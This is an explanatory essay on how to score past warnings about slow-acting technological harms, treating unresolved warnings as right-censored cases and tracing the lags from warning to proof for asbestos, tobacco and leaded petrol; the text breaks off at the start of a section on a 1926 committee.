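# Scoring warnings about slow-acting technological harms: latency and unresolved cases

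## Why slow harms make warnings hard to score

Scoring warnings about technology means reviewing past public claims that a product or process causes harm and counting how many proved right. The share that proved right then serves as a guide to how much attention a new warning deserves. People on both sides of current arguments reason this way, including critics who say that warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) repeat the false alarms of earlier decades. The counting is fairly easy when a harm quickly follows its cause. It becomes unreliable when the harm takes decades to appear, or further decades to prove, because many of the warnings do not yet have an outcome to count.

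Suppose someone in London in 1925 is scoring old warnings about industrial materials and comes to asbestos. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane had called its dust injurious in 1898, and 27 years seems long enough to test her warning. The standard books on occupational disease hardly mention asbestos, and a medical journal has recently described the death of one asbestos worker. A friend in the Factory Inspectorate might also tell the assessor about an unpublished 1917 inquiry, which found that "no further evidence incriminating asbestos had come to light". *Too little, too late* (Bartrip, 1998) quotes those words from a later memorandum. The assessor therefore marks the warning "unproven" and later counts it among the warnings that failed.

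"Unproven" was an accurate label for the early warnings about asbestos. Bartrip, who thinks historians have judged the inspectors with too much hindsight, argues that there was no compelling medical or scientific evidence against asbestos before the late 1920s. The mistake was to treat this lack of proof as a sign that the dust was safe, when nobody had yet done the kind of study that could have shown the harm. The Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* confirmed that the dust caused a serious lung disease, but the investigation behind it began only in 1928.

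Edward Merewether, the doctor who examined the workers for that report, also explained why the disease had escaped notice. According to Bartrip, his reasons included that it developed slowly, that it was easy to confuse with tuberculosis, and that workers who fell ill left the industry, so inspectors no longer saw them. The industry was also small, with fewer than 4,000 employees in Britain at the 1921 census. Deane had anticipated the difficulty. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote her remark that where the injury is less obvious, the only convincing proof is reliable comparative statistics of death or health, which were "practically unattainable" for any given factory with the time and opportunity she had.

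### Warnings, lags and outcomes

A *warning* is a public, reasoned claim that a technology causes or will cause a stated harm. Private unease does not count, and neither does a general dislike of novelty, because nobody could say later whether it had come true. A warning covers only the harm it states. Deane wrote about asbestos injuring the bronchial tubes and lungs, but she did not mention the cancers it also causes, so those belong to later warnings with their own starting dates.

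A *base rate* is the share of warnings in a defined group that turn out true. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University calculated one from 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, a base rate of 58 per cent, according to the magazine Resources in its review, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. The figure applies only to that group, and a list covering other technologies or decades could give a very different one.

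Latency and the lag to proof are easily confused. *Latency* is the time from exposure to a cause until the harm appears, which for a disease depends on biology. Gee and Greenberg put it at 20 to 25 years for lung cancer from asbestos, and at about 40 years on average for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The *lag to proof* is the time from the first warning until the harm is generally accepted as proved. It includes any latency remaining when the warning comes, as well as the time it takes to get studies funded, argue over what they show, and meet the standard of evidence that scientists insist on. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution* criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept a causal link. Whether or not the criticism is fair, waiting for such evidence adds years to the lag.

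Technical change can stretch the lag further, a trap that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". A study of people who fell ill this year measures the effects of exposure to dust several decades ago. Factories have usually become cleaner since then, so a manufacturer can say that the findings apply to conditions that no longer exist. Nobody can check that claim for another 20 to 40 years, by which time the factories will have changed again.

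A warning is *vindicated* if the harm has been accepted as proved by the day of scoring, *refuted* if the harm has been accepted as absent, and *unresolved* otherwise. Its state depends on the date as much as on the warning itself. Deane's warning was unresolved in 1925 and vindicated within about six years.

Statisticians have long dealt with unresolved cases in other fields, and a test of light bulbs gives the idea. An engineer switches on 100 bulbs to learn how long they last, and has to stop after 1,000 hours, when 60 have failed and 40 are still burning. For the 60 she knows the exact lifetime. For the other 40 she knows only that it is more than 1,000 hours. If she leaves them out and averages the rest, she will think the bulbs worse than they are, because she has thrown away the best ones. If she writes down 1,000 hours for each survivor she errs in the same direction, though by less.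 The 40 bulbs are *right-censored*: their outcome had not arrived when observation ended, so she has a minimum waiting time for each and nothing more. ("Right" refers to the later end of a time line.)

An unresolved warning is right-censored in the same sense as a bulb that is still burning, except that the event being awaited is proof rather than failure. In 1925, an assessor could justifiably have recorded only "not proved within 27 years" for asbestos. Warnings are harder to handle than bulbs, partly because they start at different dates, so nearly all the recent ones are still open. Also, every bulb eventually burns out, but a false warning will never be proved. The open cases therefore include both false warnings and true ones still awaiting proof, and the two can look alike for a long time.

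### Four dates

To measure a lag, an assessor needs to know when it began and when it ended. Histories of hazards tend to blur these dates, because the year they give for the "discovery" of a danger may be that of the first complaint, the study that settled the matter, or sometimes the ban. An assessor can avoid this confusion by recording four separate dates.

| Date | What fixes it | What people dispute |
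|---|---|---|
| First warning | Someone makes a public, reasoned claim of the stated harm | Whether earlier hints were clear enough to count |
| First systematic evidence | Investigators finish a planned study that looks for the harm or its mechanism | How good the study had to be |
| Accepted proof | Scientists and official bodies in the field generally treat the link as established | Whose acceptance matters, and how much dissent to allow |
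| Decisive restriction | A ban or rule ends most of the exposure | Which country to take, and how well anyone enforced the rule |

All four require judgement. Even the first, the date of the warning, can be disputed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but adds that some may argue important clues were missed earlier. Counting from a vague early hint gives a longer lag than counting from the first clear statement, so assessors have to apply the same rule in every case.

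The lag to proof is the time between the first date and the third. The second date helps explain this lag by showing how much of it passed before anyone investigated properly, which was thirty years for asbestos.

Restricting a technology is a political decision, and it can come long after the harm is proven. Britain's first asbestos regulations, in 1931, covered only dust control in manufacturing, and a complete ban took effect in 1999. Restriction can also come before proof, which makes the warning harder to score. If a government heeds the warning and ends the exposure early enough, the harm may never grow large enough to detect, leaving the warning unresolved.

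### Proof can come in any year, refutation cannot

Vindicating a warning about a slow harm takes a different amount of time from refuting it, which makes the three states more troublesome. The rules of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that judges whether substances and other exposures cause cancer, set out this difference in unusual detail.

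Evidence that something causes cancer can appear at any time. IARC (2019) almost always requires more than one study, but in exceptional circumstances a series of individual cases may be compelling on its own if the risk is high and the exposure unusual, as with plants that contain aristolochic acid. Evidence that something does *not* cause cancer must meet much stricter conditions. Several high-quality studies in people must cover the full range of exposures that humans are known to encounter, have consistent results, leave little room for statistical error, and run for long enough. Because clinical cancer sometimes appears more than 20 years after first exposure, IARC does not accept periods substantially shorter than about 30 years as evidence that an agent is harmless. A warning that a new chemical causes cancer could therefore be confirmed in its fifth year, but studies of exposed people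 could not begin to refute it until about its thirtieth.

Even then, the refutation applies only to the cancers, populations, exposure levels and length of observation in the studies, and IARC adds that the possibility of a very small risk "can never be excluded".

After half a century of such evaluations, IARC's 2026 database lists 135 agents as carcinogenic to humans, 98 as probably carcinogenic, 329 as possibly carcinogenic, and 498 as not classifiable. The last group, nearly half of the total, contains the unresolved cases, and under IARC's rules, placement in it is not a finding of safety. The present scheme has no group for agents that IARC has found harmless. An earlier version had a group called "probably not carcinogenic to humans", but IARC only ever placed one substance in it, caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. That evaluation, reproduced in the chemical-safety database IPCS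 INCHEM, relied on animal and laboratory studies because there were no data on cancer in exposed people.

Cautious labelling partly explains why so few agents have been classed as probably not carcinogenic. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* (2019) argues that many of the unclassifiable chemicals belong in that category with caprolactam. The current rules do let a working group add a sentence calling an agent well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity, which is a partial refutation. IARC's numbers also don't give a base rate for warnings in general, since it chooses agents that somebody already has reason to suspect.

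Warnings about cancer can take decades to prove wrong, but some other warnings fail sooner. In 1976 the United States government acted on fears of a swine flu epidemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count this among the few cases in which regulators clearly acted on a false alarm. That kind of warning has a deadline, whereas a warning that a material will cause disease at some point in a working life has none, or has one so distant that the people who issued it will probably not see it pass.

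### Two opposite errors

An assessor can mistakenly treat "not yet proved" as "false" when a case is still open, as the assessor of 1925 did. The mistake is common in print. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that various authors had called false alarms in health and environmental regulation, and checked each against the scientific reviews of the day. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" of no harm, which means a probability of 67 per cent or more on the scale they used. About a third of the 88 were real risks. In another third the evidence was uncertain or in dispute, and critics had read a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Their chapter appeared in a collection sympathetic to precaution, and a stricter or looser standard would reclassify some cases, but the roughly two-thirds that failed this one are a large share of the list.

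The other error is to treat an unresolved warning as still likely true, whatever its age. People who know that officials ignored a sound warning about asbestos for decades are prone to this error, because they see the same pattern in each new warning that officials ignore. But officials ignore false warnings too. The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection consists of histories in which early warnings proved right and preventive action came late or not at all. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) admits that the lack of false alarms in the first volume was a gap. Without them, the collection cannot show how often an ignored warning is sound.

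The debate over magnetic fields from power lines illustrates this error. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* lists the claim that these fields noticeably increase leukaemia as one that research does not support. Discover's *Annals of Amplification in Journalism* reports that more than a hundred studies over three decades found no good evidence of a link to cancer, yet campaigners continue to raise the alarm. The major scientific bodies doubt the link but also suggest further research, so anyone who wants to call the question open can do so. Three decades of studies without good evidence ought to lower the estimated probability of a link, even if no committee ever declares the matter closed.

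Counting unresolved warnings as either false or true is an error that matters more when more cases are unresolved. Suppose that, of twenty warnings, eight are vindicated, four are refuted and eight are unresolved. Two assessors who agree on all of these facts could still report that 40 per cent or 80 per cent of warnings come true, depending on whether they count the unresolved ones as false or true.

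Mazur used controversies a generation old because time and deeper knowledge had changed the verdict on many of them since 1977, when the book from which he took his cases appeared. That is sound practice for a historian, but it leaves out recent warnings, which are the ones people most want to judge. To include them, an assessor must first estimate how long true warnings usually take to be proved, using the lags in settled cases such as asbestos, tobacco, leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. The assessor can then weight each unresolved warning according to its age and estimate the share that come true. These estimates make it possible to calculate how far each further year without proof should lower the odds that a particular warning is true, and to apply the result to warnings about AI, most of which are still recent.

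## Asbestos and tobacco: from first warning to accepted proof

Asbestos has at least three lags between warning and proof, because people warned about its diseases at different times. The warning about asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, dates from 1898. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers began in the 1930s, and a South African team warned about mesothelioma in 1960. Cigarettes also cause many diseases, but the evidence on lung cancer settled the argument. Part of each delay came from the slow growth of the disease, and the rest came from people, including officials who did not investigate and companies that hid or disputed others' findings.

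### Asbestosis, 1898 to 1931

Deane gave her warning because doctors had attributed injuries of the bronchial tubes and lungs to this kind of dusty work, and because Thomas Legge, the government's medical inspector of factories, had examined asbestos dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. A year later Montague Murray, a physician at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines comb out the fibre. The man told Murray that he was the only survivor of the ten people who had been working in that room when he started, and that the others had died at about thirty. He died within a year, and Murray found heavy scarring in his lungs, as Lean (1996) recounts in *It took 80 years to act*.

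Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases. He added that factories were reportedly taking considerable trouble to control dust, which made the disease less likely in future. The committee left asbestos disease off its list of diseases eligible for compensation. According to Gee and Greenberg, nobody checked the story of the nine deaths or investigated the other workers at the factory. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers.

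Bartrip warns that nobody at the time saw the early signs listed together, as they are here, where they look hard to miss. Asbestos took up fewer than six lines in the 536-page 1899 volume of the factory inspectors' reports. Edgar Collis, a medical inspector who had commented on asbestos in 1910, left it out of his lectures on dust diseases five years later.

Interest revived in 1924, when the pathologist William Cooke examined the lungs of Nellie Kershaw, a spinner at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale, and told her inquest that asbestos had killed her. Her doctor said he saw ten or twelve such cases a year. In February 1928, the medical officer of health for Glasgow reported a hospital patient with scarred lungs who had worked with asbestos, and the Factory Department asked Merewether to find out whether this was a coincidence.

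Merewether gave clinical and X-ray examinations to 363 people whose daily work exposed them to pure or nearly pure asbestos dust, while the factory inspector C. W. Price studied how to control it. About a quarter of the workers had asbestosis. The figure was 66 per cent among those with 20 years or more in the industry and zero among those with less than four. (Lean gives 80 per cent for the long-serving group.) Coincidence would not explain such a steep rise with years of service. The survey probably undercounted cases, because he examined only people who were still at work. Regulations followed in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report.

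### Lung cancer and mesothelioma, 1932 to 1964

The warning about lung cancer began with reports of individual cases. In 1932 a freelance investigator, Ronald Tage, told the Trades Union Congress about three workers at a London factory who had cancer as well as asbestosis, and similar reports soon appeared in British, American and German journals. The German authorities accepted a causal link in 1938 and made the disease eligible for compensation in 1943. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a later review, adds that the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge had produced lung tumours in mice by making them inhale asbestos.

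British doctors still disagreed. In *Carcinoma and Asbestosis of the Lung*, Owen (1951) noted that statistical analysis was difficult with so few asbestos workers and published cases, so he reported another case. The patient was a 39-year-old ship's steward who had spent twelve months in an east London asbestos factory twenty years earlier.

Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, supplied the missing statistics after Turner Brothers asked him in 1953 to study its Rochdale workers. He followed 113 men who had probably been exposed to asbestos at work for at least 20 years, and compared their deaths with the number expected at national rates for men. Thirty-nine had died, against 15.4 expected. Eleven had died of lung cancer, more than ten times the 0.8 expected. The company's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955.

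Mesothelioma is so rare in people who have not been exposed to asbestos that a cluster of cases is evidence in itself. In 1955 a South African doctor, Sleggs, noticed such a cluster near the asbestos mines and sent specimens to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. The two then toured the mining district, asking colleagues and relatives where the dead had worked and lived. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 cases, all but one with probable exposure to blue asbestos. Gee and Greenberg give 47 cases, all but two with known exposure. The association was very strong on either count, and some of the victims had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children.

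Four years later, *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) reported on people who used asbestos products rather than made them. A manufacturer had refused Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, access to its records, so he used a trade union's instead. The study traced 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943 and followed them to the end of 1962. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the chest), against 6.6 expected. Four of the 255 who died had mesothelioma, a very high number for such a rare tumour. In London, Newhouse and Thompson examined the hospital records of 76 mesothelioma patients and found that more than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the others had lived within half a mile of one asbestos factory. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

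### Why short studies found nothing

Turner Brothers had investigated cancer deaths around Rochdale three times and found no evidence of lung cancer in asbestos workers. The company's doctor, J. F. Knox, admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". He was also reassured by a 1952 visit to Canadian mines, where he heard that many men over 70 were still active and vigorous. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the people who could prove the harm are dead or too ill to attend.

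A competent statistician would also have found little by looking too early. Peto, Decarli and colleagues (1999), in *The European mesothelioma epidemic*, put the yearly rate of mesothelioma at roughly the third power of the time since first exposure. If the yearly rate grows as the cube of time, the running total grows as the fourth power. Take a workforce that will suffer 16 mesotheliomas within 40 years of starting work, and ignore deaths from other causes. The number to expect by year *t* is then 16 × (*t*/40)⁴:

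| Years since first exposure | Expected cases so far | Chance of having seen none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 20 | 1 | 37% |
| 30 | 5 | under 1% |
| 40 | 16 | practically zero |

Someone who studies these workers for ten years will almost certainly, and correctly, report no cases. After 20 years, the chance of finding none is still more than one in three, although three-quarters of the deaths in the following 20 years will occur in the last ten. Lung cancer has a shorter latency, but the same difficulty arises. Among Selikoff's insulation workers, the excess became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up.

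The relevant time in such a study runs from the worker's first exposure, not from the start of the research. Doll and Selikoff got their answers fairly quickly because they chose men who had already breathed asbestos dust for decades. A researcher studying a new industry cannot do this because no one has been exposed for that long.

### The latency lacuna

Old industries present the opposite difficulty, called the latency lacuna, because their long-serving workers spent their early years in conditions that have since changed. The excess of lung cancer that Doll found in 1955 was among men who had started at the factory before the dust controls of 1931. Only a few men had worked under those controls for the necessary 20 to 25 years, so he could not tell how dangerous the improved factory was.

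The gap let people keep claiming, for most of a century, that cleaner working conditions had reduced the danger. Murray made this claim in 1906. Knox and his colleagues made it at a New York conference in 1964, when they suggested that the special hazards in the regulated areas of the Rochdale factory might "have been completely eliminated". They may have been right about those areas, and nobody could yet have shown otherwise, but their claim did not cover insulation workers and other users of asbestos, whose exposure was worse.

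In 2005, the epidemiologist Julian Peto conceded that the statistics would not confirm for thirty years what he and his co-workers had assumed, that asbestos exposure in Britain was now negligible, according to Cancer Research UK's *Mesothelioma deaths to peak by 2015* (2005). He got around this delay by measuring the dust in people's lungs instead of waiting for deaths. In *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain*, Gilham, Rake and colleagues (2018) counted blue and brown asbestos fibres in lung tissue from patients who had had surgery for lung cancer or a collapsed lung. Men born in 1940–44 had an average of 62 fibres per milligram, men born in 1965–69 about 7, and men born in 1985–89 about 0.5.

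The last figure rests on three fibres in samples from 21 men, so it is only a rough guide. But for the generations old enough to compare, the fibre counts fell along with mesothelioma deaths before age 50, which makes the counts a reasonable early measure of risk. Such a measure shortens the wait considerably, but it was available here only because earlier research had established what the fibres do.

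### Forecasts and deaths

Once the cause was known, the long latency made mesothelioma unusually predictable, since most of the people who would die of it over the following decades had already inhaled the dust. In *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain*, Peto, Matthews and colleagues (1995) analysed deaths since 1968. They found that the rate rose with age in much the same way in every generation, and that men born in the 1940s had the highest risk. From this pattern they forecast a peak of 2,700 to 3,300 male deaths a year around 2020. The peak would be lower, about 1,300 around 2010, if much of the recorded rise came from doctors getting better at recognising the disease and that improvement had stopped. A minister gave Parliament the full range of 1,300 to 3,300, alongside a figure of 861 for 1991 (Hansard, 1995).

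Ten years later the main forecast looked too high, because death rates in the 1990s had risen more slowly with age than its model predicted. In *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain from 2002 to 2050*, Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005) replaced that model with one based on the rise and fall of asbestos exposure. They predicted a peak of 1,950 to 2,450 deaths a year, men and women together, between 2011 and 2015.

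The official counts fall between the two forecasts. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports in *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* that mesothelioma killed an average of 2,508 people a year from 2011 to 2020, including 2,091 men. Deaths fell to 2,146 in 2024, including 1,771 among men.

| Forecast | Predicted peak | Recorded average, 2011–2020 |
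|---|---|---|
| 1995, main forecast | 2,700–3,300 men, around 2020 | 2,091 men |
| 1995, if better diagnosis explained the rise | 1,300 men, around 2010 | 2,091 men |
| 2005 | 1,950–2,450 men and women, 2011–2015 | 2,508 men and women |

The 1995 forecast was too high by at least a fifth. The 2005 forecast was slightly too low at the peak and will be further off over the long run. It predicted 65,000 deaths between 2002 and 2050, but Britain recorded 47,281 from 2005 to 2024 alone, according to the regulator's *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). These are still good results for predictions made up to 25 years ahead. Deaths kept rising for at least 15 years after 1995, as the first forecast had warned, even though asbestos imports had already fallen steeply.

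The forecasters were far less sure about recent exposure. Hodgson and colleagues noted that deaths up to 2001 gave "virtually no information on exposures in the previous 20 years". In 1999, forecasters had also predicted that male mesothelioma deaths in Western Europe would rise from 5,000 in 1998 to about 9,000 around 2018. But in *The Mesothelioma epidemic in Western Europe* (2004), Pelucchi, Malvezzi and colleagues saw signs that deaths in France, Germany and Italy were levelling off.

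### From proof to prohibition

Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999, 68 years after the first regulations. The United States took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to phase out most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1991. The agency issued a new one in March 2024, banning the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. That was 126 years after Deane's warning, as Scientific American points out in *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

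The Trump administration considered reopening the 2024 rule and then dropped the idea, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*. Chemical companies' associations had sued to weaken the rule, while a union and several health groups had sued to make it stricter. On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had shown standing (the right to bring the case), so the court did not consider whether the rule was sound. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the ban therefore survives as written, but that "legacy" asbestos, left from earlier uses, remains unregulated.

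### Tobacco, 1912 to 1964

In a 1912 book, the American physician Isaac Adler called lung cancer one of the rarest diseases and mentioned tobacco as a possible cause, but did not press the point. Fritz Lickint, a doctor in Dresden, gave a clearer warning in 1929. He reported that most patients with lung cancer were smokers and argued that smoking was to blame. Because most men smoked anyway, testing his argument required a comparison with people who did not have the disease.

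In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller of Cologne compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar age. This was an early *case-control study*, in which researchers start from people with and without a disease and ask about their past. Three of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 14 of the healthy men. The heaviest category of smokers included 25 patients and four healthy men. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger of Jena compared 93 patients with 270 other men, and found that about 3 per cent of the patients and 16 per cent of the others were non-smokers. Their paper appeared during the war, from a university where the Nazi government was funding research against tobacco, and few scientists abroad noticed it.

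*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) begins with the official figures for England and Wales, where deaths recorded as lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Doll had at first suspected tarred roads and car exhaust. He and Austin Bradford Hill, a medical statistician, arranged interviews with 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 other patients of the same sex and age group. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. Earlier that year, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published an American study of 684 patients with a similar result.

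Doll and Hill then began a study that recorded people's smoking habits before they fell ill. In October 1951 they wrote to the doctors on the medical register to ask about their smoking, and then tracked the causes of their deaths. About 40,000 replied, including the 34,439 men whose deaths the *British Doctors Study* eventually followed for 50 years. The first results came in less than three years. By 1954, 36 of the men aged 35 and over had died of lung cancer, all of them smokers. By 1956 there had been 84 such deaths, and the death rate among the heaviest smokers was more than twenty times the rate among non-smokers. Like Selikoff's insulation workers, the doctors had been exposed for decades when the study began, so even a short follow-up caught the disease late in its development.

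Official acceptance followed in stages. Britain's Medical Research Council stated in 1957 that smoking was a cause of the rise in lung cancer, and the Royal College of Physicians published its report *Smoking and Health* in 1962. In January 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General reached the same conclusion about men. It combined seven studies of the same kind as the doctors' study and found that smokers died of lung cancer at nearly eleven times the rate of non-smokers.

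### Cigarette sales and the cancers that followed

In the United States, annual cigarette sales rose from about 54 per adult in 1900 to more than 4,300 in 1963, then began to fall. Lung cancer killed about 5 in every 100,000 men in 1930. That yearly rate peaked at about 90 around 1990, nearly three decades after sales peaked. Women took up cigarettes later than men, and their death rate also peaked later, in the late 1990s.

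Comparing cigarette sales with lung cancer deaths in the same year would have been badly misleading at both ends of this period. In 1920 Americans were smoking heavily and lung cancer was hardly visible, which looked like evidence of safety. In the 1970s and 1980s sales per adult were falling while deaths kept rising, which might have suggested another cause. The two curves match only when deaths are compared with sales about 25 to 30 years earlier. That match would not have proved by itself that smoking caused lung cancer, since sales of cars and petrol had also soared early in the century, so the studies of individual smokers mattered a great deal.

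### The objections of the 1950s

Some critics doubted that lung cancer was really increasing. Chest X-rays had become more common since the First World War, and doctors might have been finding cancers they used to miss. But better diagnosis should have raised the figures for both sexes, and the rise was much steeper in men.

A more technical complaint was that patients who knew they had lung cancer might exaggerate their smoking, or that interviewers might coax the expected answer out of them. Doll and Hill could check this because some patients whom the interviewers had taken for lung cancer cases turned out to have other illnesses. These patients' smoking resembled that of the comparison group. The doctors' study then avoided the problem by recording smoking before anyone fell ill.

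Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that smokers in the new studies died more often than nonsmokers from many diseases. He doubted that one habit could cause all of them and suspected that the samples were flawed. Defenders of the studies replied that smoke contains many substances that can reach many organs, and that the excess in deaths was far larger for lung cancer than for most other diseases.

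Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of his day and a consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers, proposed that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He had some evidence for the first half of this, since identical twins were more alike in their smoking than other twins. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield of the US National Institutes of Health and five colleagues showed how much the idea would have to explain. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have the factor, then smokers will show a risk greater than that of non-smokers by

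(1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)).

However large *r* is, this ratio cannot exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, so a ninefold difference requires a factor at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. If 10 per cent of non-smokers had it, at least 90 per cent of smokers would need to have it, and if 12 per cent of non-smokers did, the explanation would be impossible. Nobody had found a gene or anything else distributed so unevenly. Genes also change far too slowly to account for a fifteenfold rise in deaths within 25 years, and the doctors who gave up smoking had a lower risk than those who carried on.

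These were fair questions for scientists to ask in 1950, and answering them improved the evidence. By 1959 the questions gave little reason to doubt that evidence, but tobacco companies kept raising them for decades.

### Biology, neglect and industry

The dates below follow the definitions given earlier. Choosing a different first warning or accepted proof would change some of the lags considerably.

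| Harm | First warning | First systematic evidence | Accepted proof | Decisive restriction | Lag to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | 1999 (UK) | 33 years |
| Lung cancer from asbestos | 1932 | 1955 | 1955–1960 | 1999 (UK) | 23–28 years |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | 1960 | 1960 | 1964 | 1999 (UK) | 4 years |
| Lung cancer from cigarettes | 1929 | 1939 | 1957–1964 | None; still on general sale | 28–35 years |

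Mesothelioma has the longest latency in the table but the shortest lag between first warning and accepted proof. The victims Wagner and Sleggs traced had been exposed to asbestos decades earlier, so almost all of the latency had passed by the time of the warning. A warning issued when a technology is new cannot be confirmed until the full latency has passed.

Latency explains less of the 33-year delay over asbestosis than one might expect. Murray's patient was dying after fourteen years of work, and the 1930 survey found the disease in people who had worked for much less time than the longest-serving group. A survey in 1906 would have had fewer workers to examine, as Bartrip's account of the small industry implies, but Gee and Greenberg think long-term medical surveys were possible then. Most of the delay occurred because nobody carried out such a survey. Latency explains more of the delay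 over lung cancer, because Merewether's workers would have needed 20 years or more of exposure before an excess of cases could appear.

Asbestos companies added to the delay in the cancer cases, though it is hard to say by how many years. They tried to suppress Doll's results, kept their records from Selikoff, and held two unpublished American reports of excess cancers in mice. Doll published anyway and Selikoff found other records, but outsiders could not use the mouse experiments. The companies' influence on what happened after proof is clearer. British authorities brought only two prosecutions under the asbestos regulations between 1931 and 1968, and the industry's cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes.

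The causes are easier to separate for tobacco, because the industry's organised campaign has a starting date. In December 1953, after reports that cigarette tar produced tumours on the skin of mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It disputed the evidence and promised money for research, which the companies then spent mostly on studying other possible causes of cancer. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memorandum that stated the campaign's purpose.

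This campaign cannot explain the quarter-century between Lickint's warning and 1954. The war, the neglect of German research and the novelty of the methods explain more of that delay than biology does, since by 1939 Müller needed only 86 patients to find a large difference. After 1954, manufactured doubt may have delayed American acceptance for part of the ten years before the Surgeon General's report. British scientists reached the same conclusion in three years. The campaign had a larger effect later, on smokers and legislators. According to Scientific American, asbestos producers copied the strategy in the 1990s and 2000s, attacking Selikoff as a zealot and claiming that only some forms of the mineral were dangerous.

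An assessor cannot tell from a company's denials alone whether a warning is true, because manufacturers have good reason to dispute both true and false warnings. But denials can make a true warning take longer to prove, so where an industry controls the records or funds the research, a given number of years without proof is weaker evidence that the product is safe.

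## Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals: from first warning to accepted proof

Researchers proved the harms of asbestos and tobacco by comparing people who had breathed the dust or smoke with people who had not. That is much harder for leaded petrol and for CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Exhaust fumes spread lead through every city, and CFCs mixed into the whole atmosphere, so there was no unexposed group. Even so, scientists accepted the warning about CFCs within about fourteen years, while the warning about leaded petrol took about sixty.

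### Lead in petrol, 1922 to 1925

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a combustion fault that limits their power. The additive cost about a penny a gallon (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*). In October 1922, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned a senior official there of "a serious menace to the public health". Making the additive had already caused several serious cases of lead poisoning, and Clark thought lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets.

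*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes what happened to this letter. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. The Surgeon General then asked the chemical company DuPont about the risk. Thomas Midgley, who led the research at GM, replied that nobody had experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

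Clark was writing privately, so his letter does not count as a public warning. The public argument began after an accident in October 1924, when five workers died and 35 fell seriously ill at a New Jersey plant that made the concentrated additive. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. But those men had breathed far more lead than any motorist would, so their deaths were little evidence of whether exhaust fumes were harmful.

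Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in a speech in April 1925 that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government woke up to the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reprints the passage. A month later, at a conference the Surgeon General held in Washington, Henderson explained that small doses worried him because lead accumulates. The conference proceedings (1925) record his example of a house painter whose body can only just cope with the lead he already takes in. A little more from the street could make such a man ill.

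Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who also quietly consulted for the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, thought 27 months of sales should have brought some suspected poisonings to light. But Henderson had predicted that the poison would act slowly, so cases might not have appeared by then. Ethyl had already suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed seven medical and scientific experts to decide whether sales could safely resume.

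### The committee of 1926

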